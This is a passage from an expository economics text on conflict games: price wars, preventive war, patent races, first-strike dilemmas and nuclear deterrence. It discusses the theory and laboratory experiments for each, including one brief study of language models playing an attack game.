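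The condition also fails if coexisting firms earn much more in total than a single survivor could. Wiseman describes two sellers at opposite ends of a market who each serve the customers nearest to them. Together they earn twice what either would earn as the only survivor, so neither can gain by ruining the other, however patient it is.

In this model, the possibility of entry can hold a cartel together, although economists usually expect new competitors to break one up. A newcomer has a reasonable chance of beating a lone survivor in a price war, so a firm that ruined all its rivals could soon face new ones. Several established firms can threaten to fight any newcomer together, and the newcomer stays out because it would probably lose. Sharing the market can therefore be more profitable than trying to take all of it. Wiseman proved that such a cartel can last if it has enough members and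 they are patient enough, although other outcomes with lower prices are also possible.

### When neither firm can safely ruin the other

Wiseman's firms can always start a price war that they might survive. *Oligopolistic Equilibrium and Financial Constraints* (Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda, 2015) studies markets where this is not always possible. Two firms choose how much to produce, cannot save their profits, and go bankrupt if they make a loss in any period. No new firm replaces one that goes bankrupt. A pair of outputs is "bankruptcy-free" if both firms avoid a loss and neither can bankrupt the other without bankrupting itself.

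If both firms have constant unit costs but one firm's is lower, no bankruptcy-free outputs exist with both firms in the market. In one example, the lower-cost firm earns 9 per period under ordinary competition and its rival earns 1. The lower-cost firm can bankrupt its rival by flooding the market for one period, while still earning 8, and then earn 12.25 per period as a monopolist. Ruining the rival costs it 1 once and gains it 3.25 in every later period, so doing so is profitable at any discount factor above about 0.24.

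This undermines the usual way firms sustain collusion, which is to threaten a permanent return to ordinary competition. The cheaper producer has no reason to keep competing when it could ruin its rival instead. In the example, at a discount factor of 0.3, it would rather do so immediately than keep to any collusive arrangement that the threat would normally support.

The result changes if costs per unit rise with output. A firm that floods the market raises its own unit costs, and as long as both firms keep their output low enough, neither can safely ruin the other. Beviá and colleagues proved a modified folk theorem for this case. Sufficiently patient firms can sustain any bankruptcy-free outputs that give each firm a higher payoff than the lowest its rival could force on it while also keeping to such outputs. If one firm breaks the arrangement, both expand production until they barely break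 even, stay there for a set number of periods, and then return to the original outputs. The punishment works because it reduces both firms' profits without eliminating either.

Very patient firms, however, generally cannot sustain outputs that leave one of them open to ruin, because the stronger firm will ruin the weaker one. Patience therefore supports restraint only where both firms are safe from elimination. A firm may not be safe even if a new one would quickly replace it. Beviá and colleagues note that, with simple demand and constant costs, a very patient firm can profit from ruining a rival even if the resulting monopoly lasts only one period. In the example, it would give up 1 and gain 3.25.

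### A rival who is growing stronger

The weak firm in Wiseman's model has a commitment problem, meaning it cannot credibly promise not to exploit a future advantage. The same problem can lead a declining state to start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects to be weaker later. The political scientist James Fearon set out a simple model of this in 1995, and Tingley (2011) restated and tested it in *The Dark Side of the Future*.

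Two states, one rising and one declining, divide a resource worth 1 in each period. The rising state proposes a split, and the declining state accepts it or fights. A war reduces each side's payoff by 0.2, and the winner keeps the whole resource from then on. The rising state has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war fought now and a 70 per cent chance from the next period onwards.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.7. The whole future stream of the resource is then worth 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.33, and the declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning it by fighting today. After subtracting the cost of war, fighting is worth 2.13. If the declining state stays at peace, it can receive at most the entire resource this period, worth 1. From the next period, the stronger rising state will offer only enough to make war unattractive. That is 0.24 per period, worth 0.56 today. Peace is therefore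 worth at most 1.56, so the declining state fights even if its rival offers it the entire resource this period.

With a discount factor of 0.3, fighting is worth only 0.80, while peace can be worth up to 1.07. The rising state can then buy peace with an offer of 0.73. If p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is the cost of war to the declining state, war follows whenever

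δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Here the turning point is a discount factor of exactly 0.5. A larger shift in power or a cheaper war lowers it.

At 0.7, both states would still prefer a large enough payment to a war, but the rising state cannot hand over more than one period's resource at a time. If it could borrow against its future income and pay the missing 0.57 at once, both would be better off than if they fought. In the McBride and Skaperdas model, by contrast, war can break out between equals even when their relative power is not changing and there is no limit on what one can pay the other.

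Robert Powell, another political scientist, developed the argument about shifting power in the 2000s. He argued that uncertainty about the enemy cannot explain the start of the Second World War. But he thought that differences in economic growth change the balance of power too slowly to cause war in this way. Wiseman replies that a gradual change can cause war if the states expect it to become large, because patient states look far enough ahead to act on it.

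Tingley tested Fearon's model with 36 students at a discount factor of 0.3 and another 36 at 0.7, where the discount factor was the chance of another period. Each student played every other student in the session once, and then they repeated the whole series. In the first series, students rejected 55 per cent of opening offers at 0.3 and 54 per cent at 0.7. In the second, they rejected 51 per cent at 0.3 and 63 per cent at 0.7. The difference in the second series is in the predicted direction but fairly weak statistically (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test).

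These totals include many offers that were too low for the declining side to accept at either discount factor. At 0.3, the average offer was only 0.56 in the first series and 0.63 in the second, below the 0.73 that theory requires. The discount factor made a much clearer difference among offers of at least 0.7. In the first series, students rejected 24 per cent of these at the lower discount factor and 43 per cent at the higher one. In the second, they rejected 35 and 61 per cent. A longer future did make people more willing to fight a rising rival that made a generous offer. But the high rejection rate at 0.3 shows that low offers can cause plenty of conflict even when the future counts for little.

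### Which assumptions produce the reversal

This result depends mainly on three assumptions. Fighting must secure an advantage that outlasts the losses it causes and that a settlement would not provide. The loser must be unable to recover and retaliate. The rivals must also be unable to make a binding deal about whatever drives the conflict, such as arms, future prices or the later use of growing power.

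Removing the loser's ability to retaliate is not enough by itself to make caring more about the future increase conflict. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had AI language models play a game that stopped at the first attack, so the victim could never respond. Attacks ended 65 per cent of games when the models did not know how long the game might last, and all of them when the models knew it would last ten periods. A definite end made conflict more common, as it does in an ordinary repeated game. The instructions ranked the outcomes but did not mention any continuing income for the winner. The comparison is also loose because the experiment did not vary patience directly.

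Several changes can weaken or remove the reversal:

- An outside authority enforces agreements on arms or prices, so a rival can bind its future self.

- A rising power can pay enough in advance to compensate a declining one.

- The rivals produce much more together than the winner could alone.

- War does damage that lasts as long as the victory and is large enough to cancel the gain.

- Neither side can ruin the other without ruining itself.

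- New competitors would soon take the prize from a lone winner.

Better information may also help. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) models contests in which both sides risk disaster until one gives way. Raising the benefits of winning makes peace less likely, because parties with more to gain hold out for longer. They may end up no better off, since they also run a greater risk of disaster. Giving them more accurate information about the benefits, without changing the average benefit, makes peace more likely. If both sides start out equally informed, slightly improving one side's information is enough.

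Patience can also help remove the conditions that make it dangerous. Courts and other institutions that enforce agreements are costly and slow to build, and McBride and Skaperdas expect people who value the future highly to have more reason to invest in them. These institutions only help if they are in place before one side decides it can win.

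## Patent races, where the first to finish takes the prize

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time, usually twenty years from the application. When several firms pursue the same invention, only one can get the patent, and the others have paid for research that may earn them nothing. Economists call this a patent race. The patent is a terminal prize, meaning that its award ends the contest. The losers normally stay in business, unlike firms ruined by a price war, but the race has no later round in which they can retaliate.

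### Paying for a better chance

Suppose two firms compete for a patent worth 100, and each firm's chance of getting it equals its share of their combined spending. A firm that spends 30 while its rival spends 10 has a three in four chance of winning. This rule follows if a breakthrough could come at any moment and doubling a firm's spending doubles its expected rate of breakthroughs.

If one firm spends x and the other spends y, the first expects a profit of

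100x/(x + y) − x.

If a firm spends x and its rival spends y, one more unit of spending raises the firm's expected prize by about 100y/(x + y)², so it keeps spending more until that gain falls to 1. When both firms do this, each spends 25. Each has an even chance of winning 100 and expects a profit of 50 − 25 = 25.

If both firms spent less, say 5 each, their chances would also be even and each would expect a profit of 45. But a firm that trusts its rival to keep to 5 does best by spending about 17.4. That gives it a 78 per cent chance of the patent and an expected profit of about 60, while its rival's falls to about 17. The four payoffs (60, 45, 25 and 17) are in the order that defines a prisoner's dilemma.

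If the same firms started a new race every year, the threat of permanent retaliation would deter this breach at any discount factor above about 0.43. In a single race, a firm that learns of a rival's extra spending only when the patent office announces the winner has no chance to respond.

A firm that discovers a breach earlier can still respond within the race. Suppose the second firm spends 5 if the first does, but sees any higher spending in time to choose its best reply. The first firm can then expect at most 25 from a breach, by spending 25, so it does better to keep to the agreement and earn 45. Restraint is therefore undermined by the combination of a terminal prize and a breach that the rival discovers too late.

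### Too many researchers after one prize

Adding firms to this contest makes it more wasteful. With n firms, total spending is (n − 1)/n of the prize, which is 50% for two firms, 75% for four and 90% for ten. Each firm ignores how its own effort lowers the other firms' chances.

The economist Glenn Loury published a fuller model in 1979. In it, each firm makes one investment at the start, which fixes its chance of success at every later moment. Each firm invests less when it has more rivals, but for any given number of firms, they all invest more than would be best for society. In Lee and Wilde's 1980 version, firms pay for research as they go and stop paying when somebody wins. Each firm then spends faster when it has more rivals, which reverses Loury's result, but competition still produces too much effort.

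Whether firms spend too much on a race depends on what the invention is worth to everyone else. Loury's comparison assumes that the winner's prize equals the invention's value to society. If customers and later inventors receive much of the benefit, even a hard-fought race may produce too little research. An agreement to go slowly could then enrich both firms while leaving the public worse off. IPdigIT's *Patent races* (2014) adds that the cost of duplicated effort depends on how scarce ideas are. If somebody else would soon have had the same idea, extra spending mostly decides who gets the patent.

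*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) explains that these early models reduce research to a single choice of investment. In these models, a firm never falls behind or pulls ahead, because past work that has not yet produced the invention gives it no advantage. Later models let firms build up knowledge and watch each other's progress, which changes who has reason to hold back.

### How a small lead can settle the race

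Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole showed in 1983 that one firm's very small lead can make the other give up. Kassab and Xie's *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (2025) uses a simple game of this type. The first of two firms to reach 16 points of knowledge wins a prize of 20. In each round, a firm can buy no points, one point for 0.2 or two points for 0.8. If both firms invest, each also gains one point from the other's work. If they tie, they share the prize.

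The table gives the equilibrium, assuming that firms consider only their current positions and not how they got there.

| Starting points | First firm's effort | Second firm's effort | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | High throughout | High throughout | 5.2 and 5.2 |
| 2 and 0 | Low throughout | None | 17.2 and 0 |
| 4 and 0 | Low throughout | None | 17.6 and 0 |

Starting two points ahead more than triples the leader's profit. The follower could gain only one point per round while the leader was also investing, so it would need at least two rounds to catch up. The leader would notice after the first round and speed up. The follower expects to lose if that happens, so it never tries to catch up, and the leader can finish cheaply at its own pace.

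When the gap is one point, the follower can catch up in one round, before the leader can respond, so both firms must be unpredictable. The leader varies between low and high effort, and the follower between high effort and none.

Fudenberg and his co-authors used the same reasoning to explain when a race continues after one firm takes the lead. The follower has a reason to continue only if it might overtake the leader, which is called leapfrogging. This can happen if a firm learns of its rival's progress only after a delay, or if the research has several uncertain stages and a lucky follower can get ahead.

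Christopher Harris and John Vickers found a similar pattern in 1985 in a race where two firms take turns to advance and progress is certain. The firm with a large enough advantage proceeds as if it were alone, and the other drops out at once. The advantage can come from being closer to the finish, valuing the prize more, or having lower costs. In their 1987 model, progress depends partly on luck, so a follower has some reason to keep going. The leader generally invests more, and both firms try hardest when they are close together.

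### What leaders and laggards can offer each other

A leader in these models loses nothing by working slowly, because it is practically certain to win and would speed up if its rival came close. Its slow pace may therefore look like restraint without being so. An outsider could not tell from the pace alone whether a leading firm would hold back under pressure.

A firm that is far behind cannot persuade the leader to hold back. Its promise to go slowly gives the leader little reason to do the same, since the leader expects it to drop out anyway. It also cannot credibly threaten to race, because it would spend money and the leader would still win. Reciprocal restraint is possible mainly between firms that are roughly level, and those firms also have the most to gain from breaking an agreement.

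In Kassab and Xie's game, that temptation is strong. If two level firms both keep to low effort, they finish together after eight rounds with a profit of 8.4 each, compared with 5.2 if they race. But if one secretly switches to high effort for the first two rounds, it gets two points ahead. Its rival's best course is then to quit, and the leader can complete the other ten points at low cost. The leader ends with a profit of 16.4, while the rival loses the 0.4 it has already spent.

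In this case the breach is decisive after two rounds, although the winner does not collect the prize until the twelfth. A rival that noticed after one round would be only one point behind and could still fight back. So a firm that wants to deter a breach must be able to detect it before the gap becomes too large to close, which can be long before anyone files for a patent.

Even if the firms watch each other closely, each still has an incentive to abandon restraint in the last round. If both have kept to low effort until then, either can spend an extra 0.6 to finish one point ahead and, under the model's rules, take the whole prize of 20 instead of half.

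These roles can change when the research is dangerous to both firms. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an equilibrium in which the leader pauses to avoid a shared disaster while the follower races to catch up.

### Races in the laboratory

Kassab and Xie had 94 people in Montreal play their game ten times each, with an anonymous partner drawn at random for each race. The players could see each other's past choices. Some races started level, and others started with one player two or four points ahead. The finish was either 16 or 8 points away. The winner earned five Canadian dollars before costs.

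Players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time, as the theory predicts. But followers were slow to give up. The table shows what players did for each size of gap between them.

| Position at start of round | No effort | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points behind | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| 3 points behind | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 2 points behind | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 2 points ahead | 3% | 24% | 73% |
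| 3 points ahead | 3% | 53% | 44% |
| 4 points ahead | 4% | 45% | 51% |

Players two points behind usually chased hard, and the leaders worked hard to stay in front, although in theory every follower in this table should stop and every leader should ease off. The gap had to reach five points or more before followers nearly always quit. A modest lead may therefore provoke a costly fight before it grows large enough to discourage anyone.

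Players who were level rarely showed restraint. They chose high effort in 82 per cent of rounds, although each would have earned more if both had chosen low effort. In long races that started level, pairs lost 27 per cent of the profit they could have earned together, compared with a predicted 38 per cent. Kassab and Xie suggest that the loss was smaller than predicted because one player often fell behind and the competition eased. Pairs were predicted to lose nothing in races with a two-point head start, but they lost 20 per cent in the long ones.

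The design gave players little chance to build trust. Two players might happen to meet again, but they would not recognise each other, so nobody could use a later race to punish a former partner for a breach. The theory of terminal prizes predicts this low rate of restraint, but the experiment had no comparison group of pairs who knew they would race each other again.

An earlier experiment gave less support to the idea that a lead settles a race. Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2001) tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, in which luck affects progress. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind, and a widening gap did not bring the race close to monopoly. Level competitors invested more near the end, but this may not have been a response to the rival, since investment generally tended to rise with progress. The results plausibly differ from Montreal's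 because a follower who might get lucky has more reason to hope, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so comparing them cannot settle the matter.

Neither experiment offered players a formal way to cooperate. Silipo (2005), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races*, let rivals form and dissolve joint research ventures as the race went on. The theory makes several predictions:

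- Firms that start level cooperate at first. They break the agreement in the last stage if they will be serious competitors in selling the product.

- If they can instead collude in the product market afterwards, they cooperate all the way and innovate jointly.

- If one firm is a single step ahead, they cooperate only in unusual cases, where the race would otherwise lose money and sharing costs saves a lot.

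- If the leader is more than one step ahead, they never cooperate.

The 86 races broadly supported these predictions, though less clearly than the theory suggests. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate at the beginning, and they tended to stop cooperating as they neared the finish, much as players do in prisoner's dilemmas with a known last round.

Silipo's second prediction is especially relevant to reciprocity because firms that expect profitable dealings after the race have a reason not to cheat before it ends, even though the patent still goes to whoever finishes first. In the model, cooperating firms also moved towards the discovery slowly, which kept their costs down but made others wait longer for the invention.

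*Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) reports experiments in which the race had no fixed end and players could win many prizes instead of one. In theory, small changes in the conditions determine whether competition continues or one firm takes a permanent lead, but the players' behaviour changed much less than the theory predicts. In most versions, one player became an entrenched leader, and investment was highest when the rivals were close. A model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often, explained this behaviour without assuming that they enjoyed beating each other.

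*Laboratory experiments in innovation research* (Brüggemann and Bizer, 2016) reviews another experiment on step-by-step innovation, by Philippe Aghion and colleagues. In that experiment, stronger competition increased investment by firms that were level and reduced it by firms that were behind. Most of this evidence suggests that competitors try harder when they are close, but the findings are less consistent on how large a lead must be before a follower gives up.

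### How exclusive patents are

All the single-prize models give the loser nothing. Suppose instead that the loser of the original contest can sell a substitute, so that winning is worth 70 and losing 30. The total is still 100, but the firms compete only for the difference of 40, so each spends 10 instead of 25. If they have agreed to spend 5 each, breaking the agreement raises a firm's expected profit from 45 to only about 47, compared with 60 when the winner takes everything. A smaller gap between winning and losing therefore makes restraint much easier, even if the rivals still cannot retaliate.

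Many patents leave the loser of the race with something. Competitors can often invent around a patent by meeting the same need in a different way, and IPdigIT notes that the standard race models fit poorly where many such alternatives exist. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner reported in 1981 that rivals had imitated about 60 per cent of the patented innovations in their sample within four years. Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 American industrial laboratories in 1994 and found that firms in most industries relied more on secrecy and a head start than on patents.

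Inventing around a patent weakens the patent holder's monopoly, but the first to finish still gains a head start. Secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to notice a breach of restraint in time to respond. Reciprocal restraint could therefore still be hard to sustain in an industry where weak patents make the prize smaller.

Inventors who finish at about the same time can receive very different rewards. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for the telephone on the same day, according to an article on the patent-law site IPWatchdog. Bell won the patent and started a successful company, while few people now remember Gray. The public would have had the telephone at about the same time from either of them. Jeffrey Kuhn and Neil Thompson developed a way to identify real races from patent records and found that races were common, particularly in information technology, and that the winners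 did more research building on the invention.

Firms that race each other repeatedly can sometimes threaten to retaliate, which they can't do when there is only one race. Cohen and his colleagues found that firms making complex products, such as telecommunications equipment, often used patents to force rivals into negotiations. One such product can depend on patents that several companies hold, so a firm that blocks a rival may later need that rival's permission. Chemical firms more often used patents to stop rivals from developing substitutes, which is closer to the winner-takes-all model.

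Repeated interaction can support restraint even without patents. *Rational parasites* (2013) models an innovator who repeatedly faces the same imitators. The imitators limit their copying because the innovator would otherwise stop investing and leave them nothing to copy. The innovator may invest more than it would with legal protection, to keep the imitators satisfied with the arrangement. An accompanying experiment gave results consistent with the theory.

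This kind of restraint requires each side to remain useful or dangerous to the other. The imitators need a working innovator, and the equipment makers need each other's patents. If one firm becomes entrenched as the leader, as happened in most of Breitmoser and colleagues' experimental races, its rivals may still be there for the next race, but they have little left to threaten it with.

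## First-strike dilemmas, where an attack can prevent a reply

A country that loses its weapons in a surprise attack may be unable to fight back, whereas the loser of a patent race can usually stay in business. If two countries could each disarm the other this way, each has to worry that the other will strike first, and that worry can give even a country that would much prefer peace a reason to attack.

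### Two people with guns

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem with an armed homeowner who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But either may shoot because the other seems about to, or because the other may expect to be shot, and so on. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears alone could lead two rational people to fight. The paper, written for the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960).

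This kind of attack is called pre-emption, which means acting first because you expect the rival to act soon. It differs from preventive war, which is a response to a slower shift in power.

The situation also differs from a prisoner's dilemma because neither side gains by exploiting a rival who holds back. The table shows one side's payoffs in an invented example, and the other side's are the same with the roles reversed.

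| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Strike | 6 | 3 |

Each side gets 10 from peace and only 6 from a successful surprise attack, so neither would attack a rival it was sure would hold back. If the rival is going to strike, however, striking as well earns 3 instead of 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both sides hold back and one in which both strike. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

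Suppose one side thinks there is a chance p that the other will strike. Holding back is then worth 10(1 − p) on average, and striking is worth 6(1 − p) + 3p. Holding back is at least as good as long as

p ≤ 4/7,

or about 57 per cent. Schelling gives a general rule for this threshold, which compares the costs of two mistakes. Attacking a rival who meant to hold back costs 10 − 6 = 4, and trusting a rival who attacks costs 3 − 0 = 3. Holding back is better while the odds of an attack, p/(1 − p), are below 4/3.

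With a threshold of 57 per cent, a side can have considerable doubts about its rival and still hold back, but the threshold falls quickly as the payoff from a successful first strike rises. If that payoff were 9, a side that attacked a peaceful rival by mistake would lose only 1 compared with peace, and the threshold would be 25 per cent. Both sides would still prefer peace to victory, but either would start a war if it saw a one-in-three chance that the other would attack.

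The suspicion can come from uncertainty about what a rival wants, errors in observing what it does, or uncertainty about how it has interpreted earlier events, which *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) treats as separate problems. For example, Sparta might have seen an Athenian naval build-up as aggressive, while Athens saw it as preserving the status quo and assumed that Sparta did too.

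### Does fear feed on itself?

Schelling found that when two calculating players each worry about the other's worry, the danger of attack either stays where it was or jumps to certainty, rather than growing gradually. Suppose each side has some known chance of attacking irrationally or by accident. In the example above, where the threshold is 57 per cent, neither side attacks on purpose if that chance is 50 per cent for both. If it is 60 per cent for one side and zero for the other, the side with no such chance will attack to protect itself, and the other, knowing this, will attack too.

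This result assumes that both sides know the two chances and choose peace whenever both can see that it is best for both. It also assumes that they decide calmly. If fear makes the homeowner's hand shake, the burglar notices and becomes more nervous, which frightens the homeowner further. The chance of a shot can then rise step by step, although neither decides to fire.

Schelling showed that a similar spiral can occur between rational governments that rely on warning systems. A radar operator may confuse bombers with seagulls. A government that fears an attack will launch its own forces on weaker evidence, which makes it less likely to be caught by surprise but more likely to act on a false alarm. Its rival then faces more danger of an accidental attack and has reason to lower its own standard of evidence. The choice of how quickly to react is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments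 would be safer if both waited for better evidence, but neither can check how much evidence the other will demand in a crisis.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, recall that in 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely showed five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and did not pass the warning on. He later said he had been guessing.

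A government may therefore gain by making its enemy feel safer. Schelling suggests that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system, and compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy one, because otherwise the two can't do business.

Scholars disagree about how often reciprocal fear starts wars. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 1995 that pre-emptive wars almost never happen. Rarity doesn't contradict the theory, which predicts peace as long as each side thinks the probability of an attack is below the threshold. But it suggests that governments seldom become that suspicious, or that surprise is seldom as useful as planners hope.

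### When the victim can still reply

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack. Suppose both sides in the example acquire it. Peace is still worth 10, but a side that strikes first now suffers a devastating reply and gets only 1. If both strike, each gets 0. A side also gets 0 if it holds back and its rival attacks.

Holding back is now worth 10(1 − p) and striking is worth 1(1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is below 1. A government that is 90 per cent sure of an attack still does better to wait, because striking first would no longer protect it.

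The victim's ability to retaliate does not have to be certain to survive an attack. If an attack has an even chance of disarming the victim, the payoffs lie halfway between the two examples. Striking first is worth 3.5, and both sides striking is worth 1.5. The threshold is about 81 per cent, compared with 57 per cent when an attack always disarms the victim.

A secure reply also deters a rival who would strike to win rather than out of fear. If a disarming strike were worth 12 and peace only 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of reassurance would make holding back the better choice. Once retaliation reduces the value of that strike to 1, neither side is tempted to strike first or has reason to fear that the other will.

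In the ordinary repeated game, restraint depends on there being a later round and on players caring enough about it. Second-strike capability doesn't depend on either, because the punishment follows within hours. It doesn't require trust, since each side can believe the worst of the other's intentions and still hold back from attacking. In the earlier condition for restraint, second-strike capability brings q, the chance that a breach wins outright, close to zero.

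But the victim must be willing to retaliate as well as able to. In the example, retaliating gains the victim nothing. Schelling takes it as widely accepted that a nation hit by a major nuclear attack would have a powerful incentive to strike back, and an attacker would be reckless to bet otherwise. The threat also works only because the attacker can avoid punishment by not attacking. A disaster that might hit both sides whoever moved first would not deter in the same way, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues about AI.

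### Weapons that steady the balance and weapons that upset it

Two gunfighters in the Old West could each kill the other, but neither was safe, because the first to shoot would probably survive. Schelling uses this comparison to distinguish a balance in which *either* side can destroy the other from one in which *both* can, no matter who strikes first. Only the second is stable, and having equal numbers of weapons does not guarantee it.

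By this reasoning, an accurate missile that can destroy the enemy's missiles is more dangerous than one that can only destroy cities, because only the accurate one gives its owner a reason to strike first. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), Schelling compares the stable arrangement, in which each side's population is exposed and its weapons are safe, to an exchange of hostages.

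The effect of a defence also depends on whether it protects people or weapons. A system with an even chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb would be little comfort to the city's residents, but one that reliably saved a large share of the country's bombers could deter the attack altogether. For deterrence, 200 bombers that are safe from attack are worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Whether American bombers were safe was an open question at the time, and Schelling referred readers who assumed they were to Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*.

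The missile submarine was the clearest example of a steadying weapon. The United States was introducing the Polaris, a missile that a submarine could launch while hidden at sea. An enemy that couldn't find the submarines couldn't destroy them in a surprise attack, so their crews had no need to fire early. Schelling thought Americans should want the Soviet Union to have such submarines too, because a Soviet government that feared losing its whole force in a surprise attack might strike first, even if the United States had no intention of attacking.

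The US Navy was meanwhile working hard on ways to find submarines. Schelling accepted that it had to, because the Soviet Union might discover a method first and because the research would help hide American submarines. But he thought the country should hope the search failed. Abbink, Dong and Huang credit submarine-based missiles with giving both superpowers a secure second strike during the Cold War. They also note that this was expensive, with American defence spending reaching 9.1 per cent of national income in 1967, much of it on weapons meant never to be used.

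Reducing the number of weapons can also make a first strike easier. Schelling imagines that a country can retaliate effectively only if at least 100 of its missiles survive an attack, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target.

| Missiles the defender has | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1/2 | about 200 |
| 400 | 3/4 | about 800 |
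| 800 | 7/8 | about 2,400 |

With 200 missiles each, the sides are close to being able to disarm each other. With 800 each, an attacker would need three times as many as the defender, and it would be hard to build that many in secret. Schelling offered this only as a warning that disarmament does not automatically make war less likely, not as a general case for arms races.

The calculation assumes that each missile can destroy only one target. If each missile instead carried three warheads that could hit separate targets, an attacker with 800 missiles could deliver 2,400 warheads. If both sides had 800 missiles, whichever fired first could reduce the other's force to about 100. Both superpowers deployed multiple-warhead missiles in the 1970s, a change that a count of missiles alone would not have shown.

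Defending cities against missiles can upset the balance too. A system that could stop 90 missiles would do little against an attack by 800, but it would stop most of a reply by 100 surviving missiles. So it would be more useful to the side that struck first. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted tight limits on missile defences, which kept their cities exposed to retaliation. The treaty also limited defences of missile sites, although Schelling's reasoning would support them.

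### First strikes in the laboratory

Experimenters have built games in which a strike prevents any reply. In *Preemptive strike* (2013), Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi gave each of two players 1,500 yen and a button. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, cost the other player 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed within a minute, both kept all their money.

Somebody might press the button out of greed, spite or fear. Greed is the wish to profit from the other person's restraint. It favors waiting here, because a player who strikes a peaceful partner ends up with 1,400 yen instead of 1,500. Spite is a willingness to pay to leave the other person worse off, and fear is the expectation that the other person will strike. To separate fear from spite, Simunovic and colleagues also ran a version in which only one player had a working button. That player had nothing to fear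 but could still be spiteful.

Almost half the players struck when both had buttons, but only one in 26 did when the other player had none. Players could have pressed out of boredom or confusion in either version, so the difference is good evidence that players struck out of fear. The researchers also offered some players a way to defend themselves. According to a review by Jeon and Mago (2026), *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, most of those who had previously struck chose the defence instead.

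Later experiments used the same game with different stakes. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (2016), Mifune, Hizen and colleagues had individuals and groups of three play it in Japan. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated it with 176 students at Hokkaido University. The table compares results for individuals. The "safe limit" is the highest chance of the other player attacking at which waiting earns at least as much as striking, assuming each player is equally likely to be faster if both press.

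| Experiment | Both wait | Strike first | Victim | Safe limit | Players who struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 yen | 1,400 yen | 500 yen | 18% | almost half |
| Mifune and colleagues | 500 yen | 400 yen | 100 yen | 40% | about 40% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 yen | 900 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |

In the original experiment, far more than 18 per cent of players struck, so a player who knew this would have earned more on average by striking too. Players were right to fear a strike, but only because others were also afraid. At Hokkaido the strike rate was below the safe limit, so those who struck would have done better to wait.

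Strikes were rarest at Hokkaido, although the safe limit was higher elsewhere, so the limit does not explain the differences between the experiments. The procedures also differed. For example, the Hokkaido researchers first sorted students into groups by their taste in paintings. In a similar version of the 2013 experiment, only about 30 per cent of players struck. Mifune and colleagues found that groups facing other groups struck about as often as individuals facing individuals, while groups facing a single person struck about twice as often.

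Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, found that among 140 Chinese students, 57 per cent struck when both players had buttons, but 32 per cent also struck when their partner had none. The instructions presented the button as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss, which may have suggested a threat where there wasn't one. When players could instead pay to block all attacks, the strike rate between two armed players fell to 13 per cent, and 46 per cent chose the block. Most strikers apparently wanted protection, but a minority still preferred to do harm. Jeon and Mago report that in two other experiments, 11 to 16 per cent of people destroyed a stranger's money when they were in no danger.

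### A long relationship with no chance to retaliate

Those games lasted a single round, so the players had no future together to protect. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) matched each player with the same partner for many rounds, in which both earned money by performing tasks. In any round, a player could pay to "deactivate" the other. The victim lost everything earned so far and most of what they could earn later, and could never strike back.

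When only one player could make an attack that prevented a reply, nobody used it. Jeon and Mago report that when both players could, the strike rate was 77.8 per cent, and most strikes came in the first round. Expecting many more rounds did not prevent these strikes, because the player struck first could not retaliate in them. Pairs that got through the first round peacefully were much less likely to fight later, so repetition could still build trust by giving each side evidence that the other was peaceful.

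Abbink, Dong and Huang then let players build arsenals. In each of twelve rounds a player could buy one "rocket" for an Australian dollar, and a strike cost 1.50. A player with more rockets could disable the other safely. If both had the same number, a strike disabled both, so equality gave each player a second strike.

When players could see each other's arsenals, nobody struck while the numbers were equal. One player got ahead in 17 of the 29 pairs, and 13 of those pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the gap opened. The other 12 pairs stayed level by buying a rocket every round. In another version, one player started half a rocket ahead, so the two could never be level, and 70 per cent of pairs ended in a strike, compared with 45 per cent when players started equal.

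These strikes are weaker evidence of fear than those in the earlier games, because a player who disabled the other no longer needed to buy rockets and could save several dollars by spending $1.50. McBride and Skaperdas's players had a similar reason to fight.

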